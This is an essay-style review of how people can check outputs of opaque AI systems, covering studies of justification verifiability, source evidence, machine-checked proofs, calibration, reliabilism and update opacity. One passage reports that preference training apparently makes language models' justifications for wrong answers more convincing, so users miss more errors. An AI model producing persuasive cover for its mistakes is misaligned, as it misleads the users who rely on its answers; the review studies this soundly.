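Suppose a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right. A user who accepts every answer judges 90 of them correctly but misses all ten errors. Her score is 0.5, because the ten wrong answers together count for as much as the 90 right ones. A user who rejects everything also scores 0.5, so to do better, a user has to tell right answers from wrong ones.

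Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial language models as raters. They first followed two open models through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. One of them, Tulu 3.1-8B, went from 32 to 88 percent accuracy on school arithmetic problems. Its error verifiability rose from 0.74 to 0.85 after the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. It fell to 0.82 after the second, in which the model learns from people's or other models' preferences between answers, and finished at 0.84.

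Zhu and colleagues call verifiability stagnant and conclude that post-training does not consistently improve it. In their detailed figures, though, verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from start to finish for both models on all four sets of questions. On arithmetic, Tulu's whole gain came from right answers. Of the wrong answers that raters had missed on their own, they caught 72 percent with the justification after the first stage, but only 60 percent after the second. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training makes the justifications for wrong answers more convincing.

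They also compared seven models of different sizes, and the more accurate ones mostly had lower verifiability scores. DeepSeek-V3 got 96 percent of the arithmetic problems right, but its justifications helped raters catch only 7 percent of the errors they had missed before. The much smaller OLMo2-7B got 75 percent right, and its justifications helped them catch 47 percent. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90 percent of competition mathematics problems right and had the highest verifiability score on them. The pattern may also partly reflect which errors remain, since a model that is nearly always right probably fails on the hardest problems, which a small rater model may be too weak to judge.

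Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to 40 competition problems. They were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the justification. The gap is about four judgements out of 152, so it doesn't show that justifications do harm, but there was no sign that they helped. The model raters agreed with the students only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The students judged only mathematics, so the test doesn't show whether the model raters resemble people on factual questions.

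Zhu and colleagues then tried rewriting the justifications while leaving the answers alone. Numbered steps, a more professional style and simpler wording all lowered verifiability on the arithmetic problems, and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. Two methods worked better because they added information:

- **Reflect-and-rephrase** compares the answer with other answers to the same question and rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. It raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics, but did not help consistently on factual questions.
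- **Oracle-rephrase** splits the justification into separate claims, has a stronger model check each one, and inserts a note beside any that are false or that it could not confirm. It raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions.

Neither method gives the user certainty. If a model makes the same mistake every time, comparing its answers won't expose it. The notes in the second method are only as good as the model that wrote them, so a user who relies on them must also vouch for that model, which is opaque too.

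### Source passages and generated explanations

A user who can read the source herself doesn't have to depend on a second model. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 people recruited online. A language model had extracted facts from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some of its answers with plausible false ones, so that about 30 percent of the answers participants saw were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked as the best matches for the answer, and the third saw an explanation generated by a language model.

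| | Whole article | Three passages | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who saw explanations missed far more errors. Judging from the averages, they accepted roughly 60 percent of the wrong answers, compared with about 20 percent for people who saw passages and 25 percent for those who had the whole article. This was offset by their accepting nearly every right answer, while the people with passages rejected about one in six.

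The study's design put the explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that another AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given, though its output sometimes included objections anyway. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might have done less damage. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the result, and professionals who compile such data may read more critically.

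Passages also have a weakness when an answer draws on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to the animal. A reader with three paragraphs can confirm that a listed threat is real without being able to tell that another was left out. On these questions, people with the whole text were the most accurate. They did significantly better than people who saw explanations, though their lead over people with passages was not statistically significant.

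In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave all 208 participants access to the evidence and varied the explanation. Participants looked at eight claims, each with a system's verdict on whether it was true, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Two documents that the system had drawn on were always one click away. Some participants saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and some saw neither.

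The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the system's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Overall, they used 73 percent of correct verdicts and 36 percent of incorrect ones. But explanations seemed to make people less inclined to look further. Of those without one, 83 percent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with one. Because every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped, but it suggests that people will look at evidence if it is close at hand. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28 percent clicked on links to outside sources.

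Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible. A source passage verifies a claim only if the source is trustworthy, which is why Fok and Weld specified a trusted one in the Einstein example.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a user can sometimes verify a result without trusting a source or the system that found it. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if each step follows from Lean's rules and results it has already accepted. It applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a language model or a professor, so nobody needs to know how the model found the proof.

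On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and the release included Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could have issues.

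Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on reporting by Retraction Watch, explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also corrected 14 more manuscripts, and a representative said that about half the results had been released without full verification. A complete Lean proof would normally rule out a sign error, because the step after the error would not follow.

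"Complete" matters because Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no such placeholders. Anyone with the files can check this.

The program certifies that the formal statement follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. A reader who wants to vouch for the theorem in the manuscript must still check that the formal statement means the same thing. For example, in Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, 3 minus 5 is 0, so a formula copied from a paper may no longer mean what its author intended. A statement may also include assumptions that nothing can satisfy, in which case it is true but does not apply to any mathematical object.

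The risk is greater if the same system finds the proof and formalizes it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of how it produced the August results. The model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean versions. If it had misread a problem, it could have made the same mistake in the manuscript and in the formal statement, and Lean would have accepted the proof. A mathematician therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* adds that the mathematical community must judge whether a result is new and who deserves credit.

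A reader can know that a theorem is true and still not understand why. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved. The colleague thought the paper so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof could let him vouch for the theorem, but he would need a readable argument to explain it to a student.

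Without a formal proof, he would have to rely on experts. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such research-level arguments are hard to verify without expert review. Another chatbot can't replace that review. The Information Age article reports that ChatGPT, when asked about one of the high-profile October results, called it a serious hallucination. That verdict is also an unverified output, so it gives a reader reason to look more closely but doesn't settle whether the proof is wrong.

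### Tests and stated confidence

Programmers who use code from a language model can run it on inputs for which they already know the right result. If a test fails, either the code or the test is wrong, but a pass shows only that the code worked on that input. Suppose a program that calculates filing deadlines is wrong for one date in 1,000. It would still have about a 90 percent chance (0.999^100) of passing 100 tests on randomly chosen dates. A programmer who suspects that leap years cause trouble would do better to test 29 February than another hundred random dates.

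Tests also share the weakness of formal statements. If a model writes both the program and the tests on the wrong assumption that weekends don't count towards a deadline, the program will pass. Somebody who knows the court's rules has to supply the expected results, or at least check them.

When testing every output is impractical, the user might be able to use the system's stated confidence to decide which ones to check. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. But a system that is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

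Now suppose the same system could sort 100 answers into a group of 80, each with a 2.5 percent chance of error, and a group of 20, each with a 40 percent chance. On average, the first group contains two errors and the second contains eight. A lawyer with time to check only 20 answers could check the second group and expect to find eight of the ten errors, compared with two if she picked 20 answers at random.

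Language models' confidence may not identify their errors well enough for this to work. Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by three measures of the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. In most cases, rewriting all of the answers or none of them worked best, whereas rewriting only some would have worked best if the measures had picked out the errors. The improvement was usually less than 0.02. Similarly, in the last section, a model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors about deceptive conversations.

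People respond to stated confidence even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues balanced their eight claims so that the system was right equally often at low and high certainty. Participants still used 63 percent of the high-certainty verdicts and only 47 percent of the low-certainty ones. A supplier that displays a confidence figure should therefore be able to show how often the system was right at each confidence level.

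### Where no cheap check exists

Some outputs can be checked, but checking every one would be impractical. In Robbins's example, a system classifies a mole as cancerous, and a biopsy can confirm or refute the classification. A hospital could not sensibly biopsy every mole that the system classified as harmless. The lawyer has a similar problem with omissions. She can look up six cited cases in an afternoon, but she may have to research the question from the beginning to find out whether the draft missed a stronger case.

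When a system makes a forecast, the user learns whether it was right only after making the decision. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details, where a system advises lending in both cases. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If relying on the system is appropriate only when it turns out to be right, the loan officer relied on it appropriately in one case but not the other, although she had no way to tell the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge her strategy, which they consider appropriate if she accepts advice when she can expect the system to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise.

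This standard is fairer to the person who has to sign, but it relies more on her expectations of the system. If she bases them only on its average record, she can at best match the system. To do better, she must know where it fails. Fok and Weld mention experienced photographers, who usually let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it goes wrong. A loan officer might learn that a system is rarely wrong when it advises lending, and spend her time checking the refusals.

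Waiting for the outcome doesn't help to check judgements such as who is the best candidate for a job. As Robbins points out, even if the applicant a system ranked first does well, the firm may have turned down a better one. A system could instead present the evidence for and against each applicant, an approach Fok and Weld discuss as a way to keep people engaged. The hiring committee could check that evidence, but it would have to defend the choice as its own judgement.

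A probability is hard to check even after the event. If the patient with the 80 percent risk score doesn't deteriorate overnight, the score may still have been right, because one in five such patients would be expected not to. If he does deteriorate, that doesn't show the score was right, since a score of 60 percent would also have fitted the outcome. The score can be tested only against the outcomes of many such patients, which are evidence of how reliable the system is.

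## Is reliability enough to justify believing an opaque system?

Suppose a hospital has followed up thousands of patients and found its risk scores accurate. For example, about 80 percent of patients given an 80 percent risk of deteriorating did deteriorate. The doctor on duty still can't see how the system reached her patient's score. According to computational reliabilism, she doesn't need to, because believing a computer's output is justified if a reliable computational process produced it.

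Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this view for computer simulations. They were answering the sceptical argument that if scientists had to survey every step behind a result before they could justifiably believe it, they couldn't justifiably believe most simulations, because no human can follow that many steps. They named four grounds for belief outside the simulation: tests of the program and comparisons of its results with the world, checks on whether the results are robust, the record of past successes and failures, and the knowledge of the experts involved.

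### Two definitions of justification

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view from simulations to algorithms in general, and contrasts two ways of justifying belief in an output.

- **Through transparency:** a person is justified in believing an output just in case somebody shows, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm arrived at it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm really took that path.
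- **Through reliability:** a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and to that end people must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators".

Durán uses "true" to mean adequate for the purpose at hand. He calls an algorithm reliable if it would usually give the right result over an appropriate range of cases, including cases nobody has tried yet, so a good record alone is not enough.

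His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. A team led by Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Someone who wanted transparency would look at the system's graph of diseases, genes and drugs, which shows that baricitinib blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells. A reliabilist would ask who built the system, what knowledge went into it and how well it had performed before.

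Durán thinks explanations can't substitute for reliability. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma point out that the program that explains a black box is also an algorithm, and usually an opaque one. A doctor looking at a heat map meant to explain a diagnosis has no more insight into how the software drew the map than into how the network made the diagnosis. If she needs an explanation before she can believe the diagnosis, she should need another before she believes the map.

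This is a good reason not to trust a heat map without checking it, and the randomisation tests described earlier support it, since some maps hardly depended on the network. But the argument doesn't apply to a list of three rules, which needs no second program to explain it, or to a source passage that the user can read for herself. Researchers can also test an explanation method, just as they test a diagnostic system. The regress therefore implies that explanation methods need evidence of reliability too.

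### Indicators of reliability

Nobody can observe an algorithm's tendency to be right, so a great deal depends on the indicators. Durán sorts them into three types.

One indicator of reliability is technical performance, which covers accuracy, error rates, and how developers handle data, choose methods and test the result. For example, a hospital can compare an algorithm's prediction of how a disease will progress with the records of similar past patients. Failures also count, as with Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software faults. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to stop the beam when the software failed.

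Another type concerns scientific practice: whether the algorithm draws on sound knowledge of its subject and whether people with the right expertise helped build it. Durán imagines a twin of BenevolentAI that finds patterns in data without using any biology. If the twin proposed baricitinib, he argues, researchers shouldn't believe it until they had related the proposal to what they knew about COVID-19 and run clinical trials. But doctors would also want trials of a drug that the real BenevolentAI proposed, so the two cases differ less than they seem to. Built-in biology gives researchers a better reason to start a trial, but the trial is still necessary.

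The remaining type is scrutiny by scientists, doctors and the public. After Richardson's team published its proposal, other researchers warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with already weak immune systems. The team accepted that limit.

Durán also describes a network that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient and rated people with asthma as low-risk. The finding was statistically accurate, but doctors had assumed that the predictions compared patients under the same standard of care, although care differed with the patient's history. A doctor would have been wrong to send an asthmatic patient home because of a low score, even an accurate one, since this might have withdrawn the care that had kept the score low.

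Durán concedes that he has no general method for weighing these indicators or resolving conflicts between them. A hospital can't add them up to get a reliability figure, and two hospitals could look at the same indicators and reasonably disagree.

Suppose two doctors use the same reliable system. One has read the validation study and knows which patients it covered, while the other has never asked whether anyone tested the system. By Durán's definition, both are justified in believing the output, because the definition mentions only the algorithm's reliability and not the user's evidence of it. Philosophers call such a view externalist. It creates a difficulty for users who must vouch for an output, because the second doctor is relying on the system blindly and couldn't tell a patient's family why she believed the score.

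*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* examines what justifies this other belief, that a system is trustworthy. A doctor who has to answer for her decision needs that justification too. The indicators can provide it only if she has some access to them, either by reading the study herself or by trusting colleagues who have read it.

### The network that classified faces as criminal

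Durán illustrates the two kinds of justification with a notorious case. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the authorities. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which Durán takes to mean that it classified about 95 percent of faces correctly.

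Wu and Zhang tried to show that the network had not merely memorised the photographs. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, no better than chance. Accuracy stayed high when they kept the true labels but changed the network's design. They then announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

Durán argues that there was no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal on the basis of his face, even though the network that classified the faces was highly accurate. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well, although it was wrong about how they move. Developers can also raise an accuracy figure by selecting the data and tuning the settings. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, but the network used only facial features.

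In his view, transparency would not have helped either. Wu and Zhang could have identified the functions inside the network that made it accurate. But citing those functions as the reason for believing the outputs would be circular, because the same functions produced the outputs.

Durán is surely right about the network. It is less clear that the case favours reliability over transparency, and he says he doesn't intend it to settle the value of either. Wu and Zhang measured accuracy by comparing outputs with labels, which doesn't involve looking inside the network. Durán lists this kind of evidence under technical performance, so they were misled by an indicator of reliability.

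Transparency might even have exposed the problem. If people in one set of photographs had smiled more often or worn collars, a network could have told the two sets apart without detecting anything to do with crime. The test with random labels wouldn't have revealed this, because shuffling the labels removes a difference in smiles just as it removes one related to crime. A heat map that highlighted mouths or collars might have revealed it, much as LIME revealed a classifier's reliance on the snow behind the wolves. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of post-hoc explanation could argue along these lines.

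Wu and Zhang's 95 percent figure also needs careful interpretation. It is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen photograph from the criminal group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one from the other group. It isn't the share of faces that the network classifies correctly, which depends on where the developers set the cut-off. Nearly 40 percent of the people in the sample belonged to the criminal group, far more than in almost any crowd on which someone might use such a tool.

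If the network really could classify 95 percent of new faces correctly in any population, it would produce true outputs most of the time, which seems to satisfy Durán's definition of reliability. He could reply that an algorithm must also have the right scientific grounding, but then reliability in the ordinary sense would not be enough. It seems better to treat the missing science as a reason to doubt that the accuracy would carry over. In another footnote, Durán himself wonders whether the network would do as well on a larger and more diverse set of photographs. On this reading, the case shows that a high score on one test is weak evidence of reliability when people have no other reason to expect the system to be reliable.

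### Microscopes and medicines

People have long relied on devices they couldn't fully explain. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* mentions stethoscopes, X-ray machines and MRI scanners, all of which extended what doctors could hear or see. Durán compares algorithms to microscopes. Confidence in a microscope comes from the laws of optics used to build and calibrate it, its user's training, and a scientific community that can accept or reject the user's reports. His three types of indicator are supposed to provide the same kind of confidence in an algorithm.

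The philosopher Eamon Duede doubts that the comparison carries over to deep learning. He argues that scientists have one kind of grounds for believing that instruments are reliable and another for believing that experts are, and that neither kind applies to neural networks.

Someone might agree because optical theory explains why a microscope works and also predicts where it will fail. An ordinary light microscope can't separate two points much less than about 200 nanometres apart, so a biologist knows not to trust finer details, even if she has never tested that particular microscope on them. A radiologist has no comparable theory to predict which scans a network will misread. She has to learn that from tests, which cover only the kinds of scan that somebody thought to include. The network may still be reliable, but belief in its output has to depend more on evidence from past cases.

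Medicines may be a closer comparison, since doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, quotes a well-known defence of opaque systems along these lines. The defence is that medical theories about causes are often shaky, and careful testing is frequently a better guide than the theory meant to explain the result. The review also gives the reply that doctors can often expect a drug to have about the same effect outside the trial, whereas a model may do much worse in another hospital in the same city.

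That reply is a problem for the Validation View, which requires only testing. Holm defends the Explanation View instead. Durán's example of poor transfer is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. IBM presented it as a success in the United States, though reporters found many of the claims inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement. The doctors may have been wrong in some of those cases, but Durán reasonably concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

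### From a reliable tool to a single output

Even a tool that is reliable in the setting where it is used can produce outputs that a doctor shouldn't believe. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for a condition that 20 of them have. Its AI system detects 95 percent of people who have the condition (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of those who don't (its specificity).

The analyst's classifier in the first section gives the correct answer for 950 of the 1,000 people, so it produces true outputs most of the time, as Durán's definition requires. Yet only 19 of its 68 positive results, or 28 percent, are right, compared with 931 of its 932 negative results.

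It is easier to see what would help if one works with odds. The odds that a person has the condition are the number of people like her who have it divided by the number who don't. A new piece of evidence changes the odds as follows:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is in someone with the condition than in someone without it. For a positive result from this system it is 95 divided by 5, or 19. The odds before the test are 20 to 980, so the odds afterwards are

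$$\frac{20}{980} \times 19 \approx 0.39$$

which is a probability of about 28 percent. Now suppose that the doctor orders a blood test with a likelihood ratio of 10, and that its errors have nothing to do with the system's. If this test is positive as well, the odds rise to about 3.9, a probability of roughly 80 percent.

To follow the patients through, let the blood test be positive in 80 percent of people who have the condition and 8 percent of people who don't:

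| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Share who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System positive | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| System and blood test positive | 15 | 4 | about 80% |
| System positive, blood test negative | 4 | 45 | about 8% |

The doctor did all this without knowing anything about the network's inner workings. To that extent the reliabilists are right that an opaque tool can supply evidence, since a positive result raised the probability of the condition from 2 percent to 28 percent. But she would have been wrong to tell a patient he had the condition simply because the system was reliable. She also needed to know how common the condition was among the people the clinic screened, which is not a fact about the system. In a specialist clinic where 30 percent of patients have the condition, a positive result from the same system would be right 89 percent of the time.

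A reliabilist can answer that the doctor should consider a narrower process, such as "positive results in this screening clinic", which isn't reliable. That gives the right verdict here, but it doesn't settle how narrow the process should be. The patient is also a woman, over 60 and a smoker, and the system may have a different error rate for each of these groups. Philosophers call this the generality problem. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes its practical side. Researchers can compare a system with doctors across the whole population, in one community, or among patients with a particular disease. Whether the system or the doctors do better may depend on the comparison, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to the others.

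The blood test helped because its errors were independent of the network's. A second network trained on the same images might have made the same mistakes as the first. If its output always matched the first network's, it would leave the probability at 28 percent, however accurate it was.

Explanations count as evidence in the same way. Suppose a heat map highlights a plausible spot for 90 percent of correct positive results and 80 percent of mistaken ones. A plausible highlight then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, so it would raise the probability that a positive result is correct from 28 percent to about 30 percent. The Explanation View is most attractive where explanations of wrong outputs look clearly different from explanations of correct ones, but the experiments described earlier found few such cases.

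In interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians asked for error rates, numbers of false positives and proper clinical validation before they would use a system routinely. They also worried that AI systems tend to favour sensitivity over specificity, which produces more false alarms. One radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

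### Could the belief easily have been false?

Some philosophers think that a doctor can have excellent evidence that a system is reliable, get a correct output from it, and still not know that the output is correct. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) discuss a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. He has evidence that the system is reliable, but it might be malfunctioning, he can't check its output, and the stakes are high. They argue that if his belief turns out to be true, it is true by luck and therefore isn't knowledge.

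A stopped clock illustrates this kind of luck. Someone who glances at it just when it happens to be right forms a true belief about the time, but she would have been wrong a few minutes later. Many philosophers therefore accept a safety condition on knowledge, which is that a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. Schmidt and colleagues defend a version called Safety*, which they apply relative to the doctor's perspective. From that perspective, the system could easily be wrong about this patient, despite his evidence that it is generally reliable. If Safety* is necessary for knowledge, he doesn't know that the system's output is correct.

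*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing outputs with beliefs that rest on statistics alone. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million has an excellent reason to think it will lose, yet many philosophers deny that she knows it. The paper connects safety with robustness, which is whether an output would stay right if details that shouldn't matter were different. The husky classifier could label a dog on grass correctly, but it would have classified the same dog as a wolf if there had been snow in the background. On this account, explanations can contribute to knowledge by exposing such shortcuts.

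*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* applies a related distinction to language models, the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between accurate and apt performances. A performance is accurate if it succeeds and apt if it succeeds through competence. If a gust of wind blows an archer's badly aimed arrow onto the target, the shot is accurate but not apt.

A reliabilist can reply that if engineers maintain the system well and it hardly ever malfunctions, the doctor's belief could not in fact easily have been false, whatever he is able to see. Safety* gives a different result because it depends on the doctor's perspective. But then it seems to call much ordinary medical knowledge into question. A doctor who reads a potassium level on a laboratory report can't check the analyser either, yet most people would say she knows the level.

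Defenders of Safety* could point out that laboratories run control samples and that technicians understand how analysers go wrong. This difference makes the potassium reading safer, but it has little to do with whether the doctor understands the analyser. If a hospital ran control cases through an AI system every morning and stopped using it if the answers changed, the doctor's belief would become safer even though the system stayed just as opaque.

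The reliabilist can also give up the claim to knowledge. Durán's definition concerns justified belief, and doctors constantly act on beliefs that fall short of knowledge. *Beyond Automation* asks whether a system's probability can reasonably count as knowledge for this decision and this patient. When it can't, the doctor can still vouch to her patient that the system puts the risk of the cancer returning at 10 percent, and that its estimates have matched the outcomes of similar patients. If she promises that the cancer won't come back, she is claiming more than her evidence supports, and the safety argument applies even if the promise turns out to be true.

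### When the data or the model change

The advice to cite a system's track record assumes that the record still applies. Hatherley discusses dataset shift, in which a system does worse because the data it receives no longer match the data it learned from. This can happen when a hospital replaces its records software, when wealthier people move into the area it serves, or when a celebrity announces that she has a rare disease and worried people ask for tests.

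In the screening example, a rush of healthy visitors could reduce the share of people with the condition from 2 percent to half a percent. The chance that a positive result is right would then fall from 28 percent to about 9 percent, even though the system's sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed.

Developers usually respond to shift by retraining the model on newer data. But small changes in training, even presenting the same data in a different order, can produce a noticeably different network. A doctor may therefore enter the same details for two patients, one before an update and one after it, and get different diagnoses, and the newer one isn't necessarily better. The same can happen at two hospitals that update their copies separately.

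Hatherley calls the resulting problem update opacity. It occurs when experts can't tell on inspection why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Ordinary post-hoc explanations deal only with the current version, so they don't remove the problem. Hatherley suggests that developers might produce explanations that compare versions, but expects these to be approximations with the usual faults.

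Testing the new version doesn't fully solve the problem either, because users learn from experience when to rely on a system. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted what users had learned and the joint performance of people and system dropped. That study also proposed a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

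Suppose the old version got 90 cases out of 100 right and the new one gets 93, including 84 of the original 90. The score is 84/90, or about 93 percent. The new version is more accurate, but six of its seven errors are in cases the old one got right. A radiologist who had learned where the old version failed, and checked only there, would miss those six.

One objection is that human experts change their minds too, and that medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about why her advice has changed, that small changes in what she has learned rarely transform her judgement, and that she affects far fewer patients than an AI system does. He adds that unexplained changes also do harm when people make them, as when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

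None of this refutes computational reliabilism, since Durán's definition includes maintenance and he describes justification as provisional. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* likewise treats how scientists should evaluate an opaque method in a particular context as a separate question. But the practical demands grow, because a validation study is evidence only about the version tested. A hospital therefore needs to test each update on its own recent patients and tell the staff what has changed.

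Hatherley's other objection concerns disagreement. A doctor examines a patient and favours one treatment, while the system recommends another. If reliability were all that mattered, she should follow whichever is more reliable. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that once AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy and reliability, doctors will have at least a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with those of the systems. Hatherley answers that people seldom know which of the two is more reliable for the patient at hand, and that studies claiming that a system is superior have often turned out to exaggerate.

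Knowing the system's reasons would help the doctor in such a disagreement. *Critical Engagement* defends transparency by arguing that if doctors can assess a system's reasons as they would a colleague's, they can revise their own judgements and become better doctors, which a reliable verdict alone doesn't help them do. That benefit depends on the reasons being faithful, or at least being good arguments.

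Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable algorithm can justify believing its output, but that doctors still have to deliberate about what to do, since the best treatment also depends on what the patient wants.

### Judging the person and the system together

A patient usually relies on a report signed by a doctor, not on the algorithm's output alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) therefore apply reliabilism to the person and the system together. They propose that a third party, such as a patient or a regulator, is justified in believing the pair's joint output if and only if their interaction is reliable for the task.

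Ferrario and colleagues treat complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, as an indicator that the pair is reliable. A history of such results is evidence that the person and the system correct each other's mistakes. But they don't regard complementary performance as necessary for reliability. If a system never made a mistake, nobody could improve on it, yet a doctor who always followed it would be perfectly reliable. Complementary performance isn't sufficient either, because it only shows that the pair does better than each member alone. A person who is right half the time and a system that is right 55 percent of the time could reach 60 percent together, which is still too low for a patient to rely on.

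They acknowledge other limits of the indicator. A hospital can calculate it only afterwards, when it knows the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to accept tonight's output. An average can hide that the pair does badly with one group of patients. The gain may also take so much time and effort that it isn't worth having, so they recommend reporting the time and effort as well.

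This indicator is also rare. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies, in which people with AI help frequently did better than people alone. But on average, the pairs did not beat whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, and in prediction tasks they did significantly worse. Results were better for creative tasks, such as making images. Few hospitals could therefore offer this indicator as evidence for a diagnostic system, although its absence wouldn't prove that the doctors who use the system are unreliable.

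Considering the doctor and the system together brings the evidence closer to what the patient depends on. But complementary performance doesn't guarantee that the doctor catches the system's errors, as the invented X-ray example showed. Ferrario and colleagues list other relevant indicators, including how often people rightly override the system, whether they have been trained in how it fails, and whether anyone tells them about updates.

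## Can science rest on results that nobody can fully vouch for?

A patient who relies on a doctor and an AI system can at least ask the doctor to answer for the report she signed. But scientists often can't vouch for everything in a paper they wrote together, even when they used no AI. Suppose 80 people publish a measurement of how long a particle lasts before it decays. The engineers who built the detector can't check the statistics, the statisticians can't check the electronics, and nobody has time to repeat everyone else's work.

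The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660 to promote science, took the motto "Nullius in verba", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* translates roughly as "take no one's word for it". The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that modern research can't work like that. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) reports his argument that no single researcher has the full justification for a team's result. On this argument, either only the team knows the result, or its members know it individually, with trust in their colleagues replacing part of the evidence. Hardwig later called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

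Such trust can be rational because scientists place conditions on it. They train one another in accepted methods, review one another's papers, and record their work so that other experts can check it. But these controls also depend on trust, since a reviewer may be careless and a laboratory notebook may contain false entries.

### Where opaque tools break the chain

Koskinen argues that AI undermines this arrangement. Her argument has six steps:

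1. Scientists can't check everything their colleagues contribute, so they have to trust them.
2. This is moral trust, which a colleague can betray, and not just reliance. Scientists can therefore place it only in agents who can take responsibility for what they do.
3. AI applications are not such agents, so scientists can rely on them but can't trust them.
4. Relying on an instrument is still acceptable if somebody trustworthy understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. When people cross a bridge, they trust the engineers and builders.
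5. Many AI applications are essentially opaque, so nobody fully understands how they reach their results, including the developers.
6. Nobody can therefore take full, informed responsibility for them, and scientists who use them rely on them blindly.

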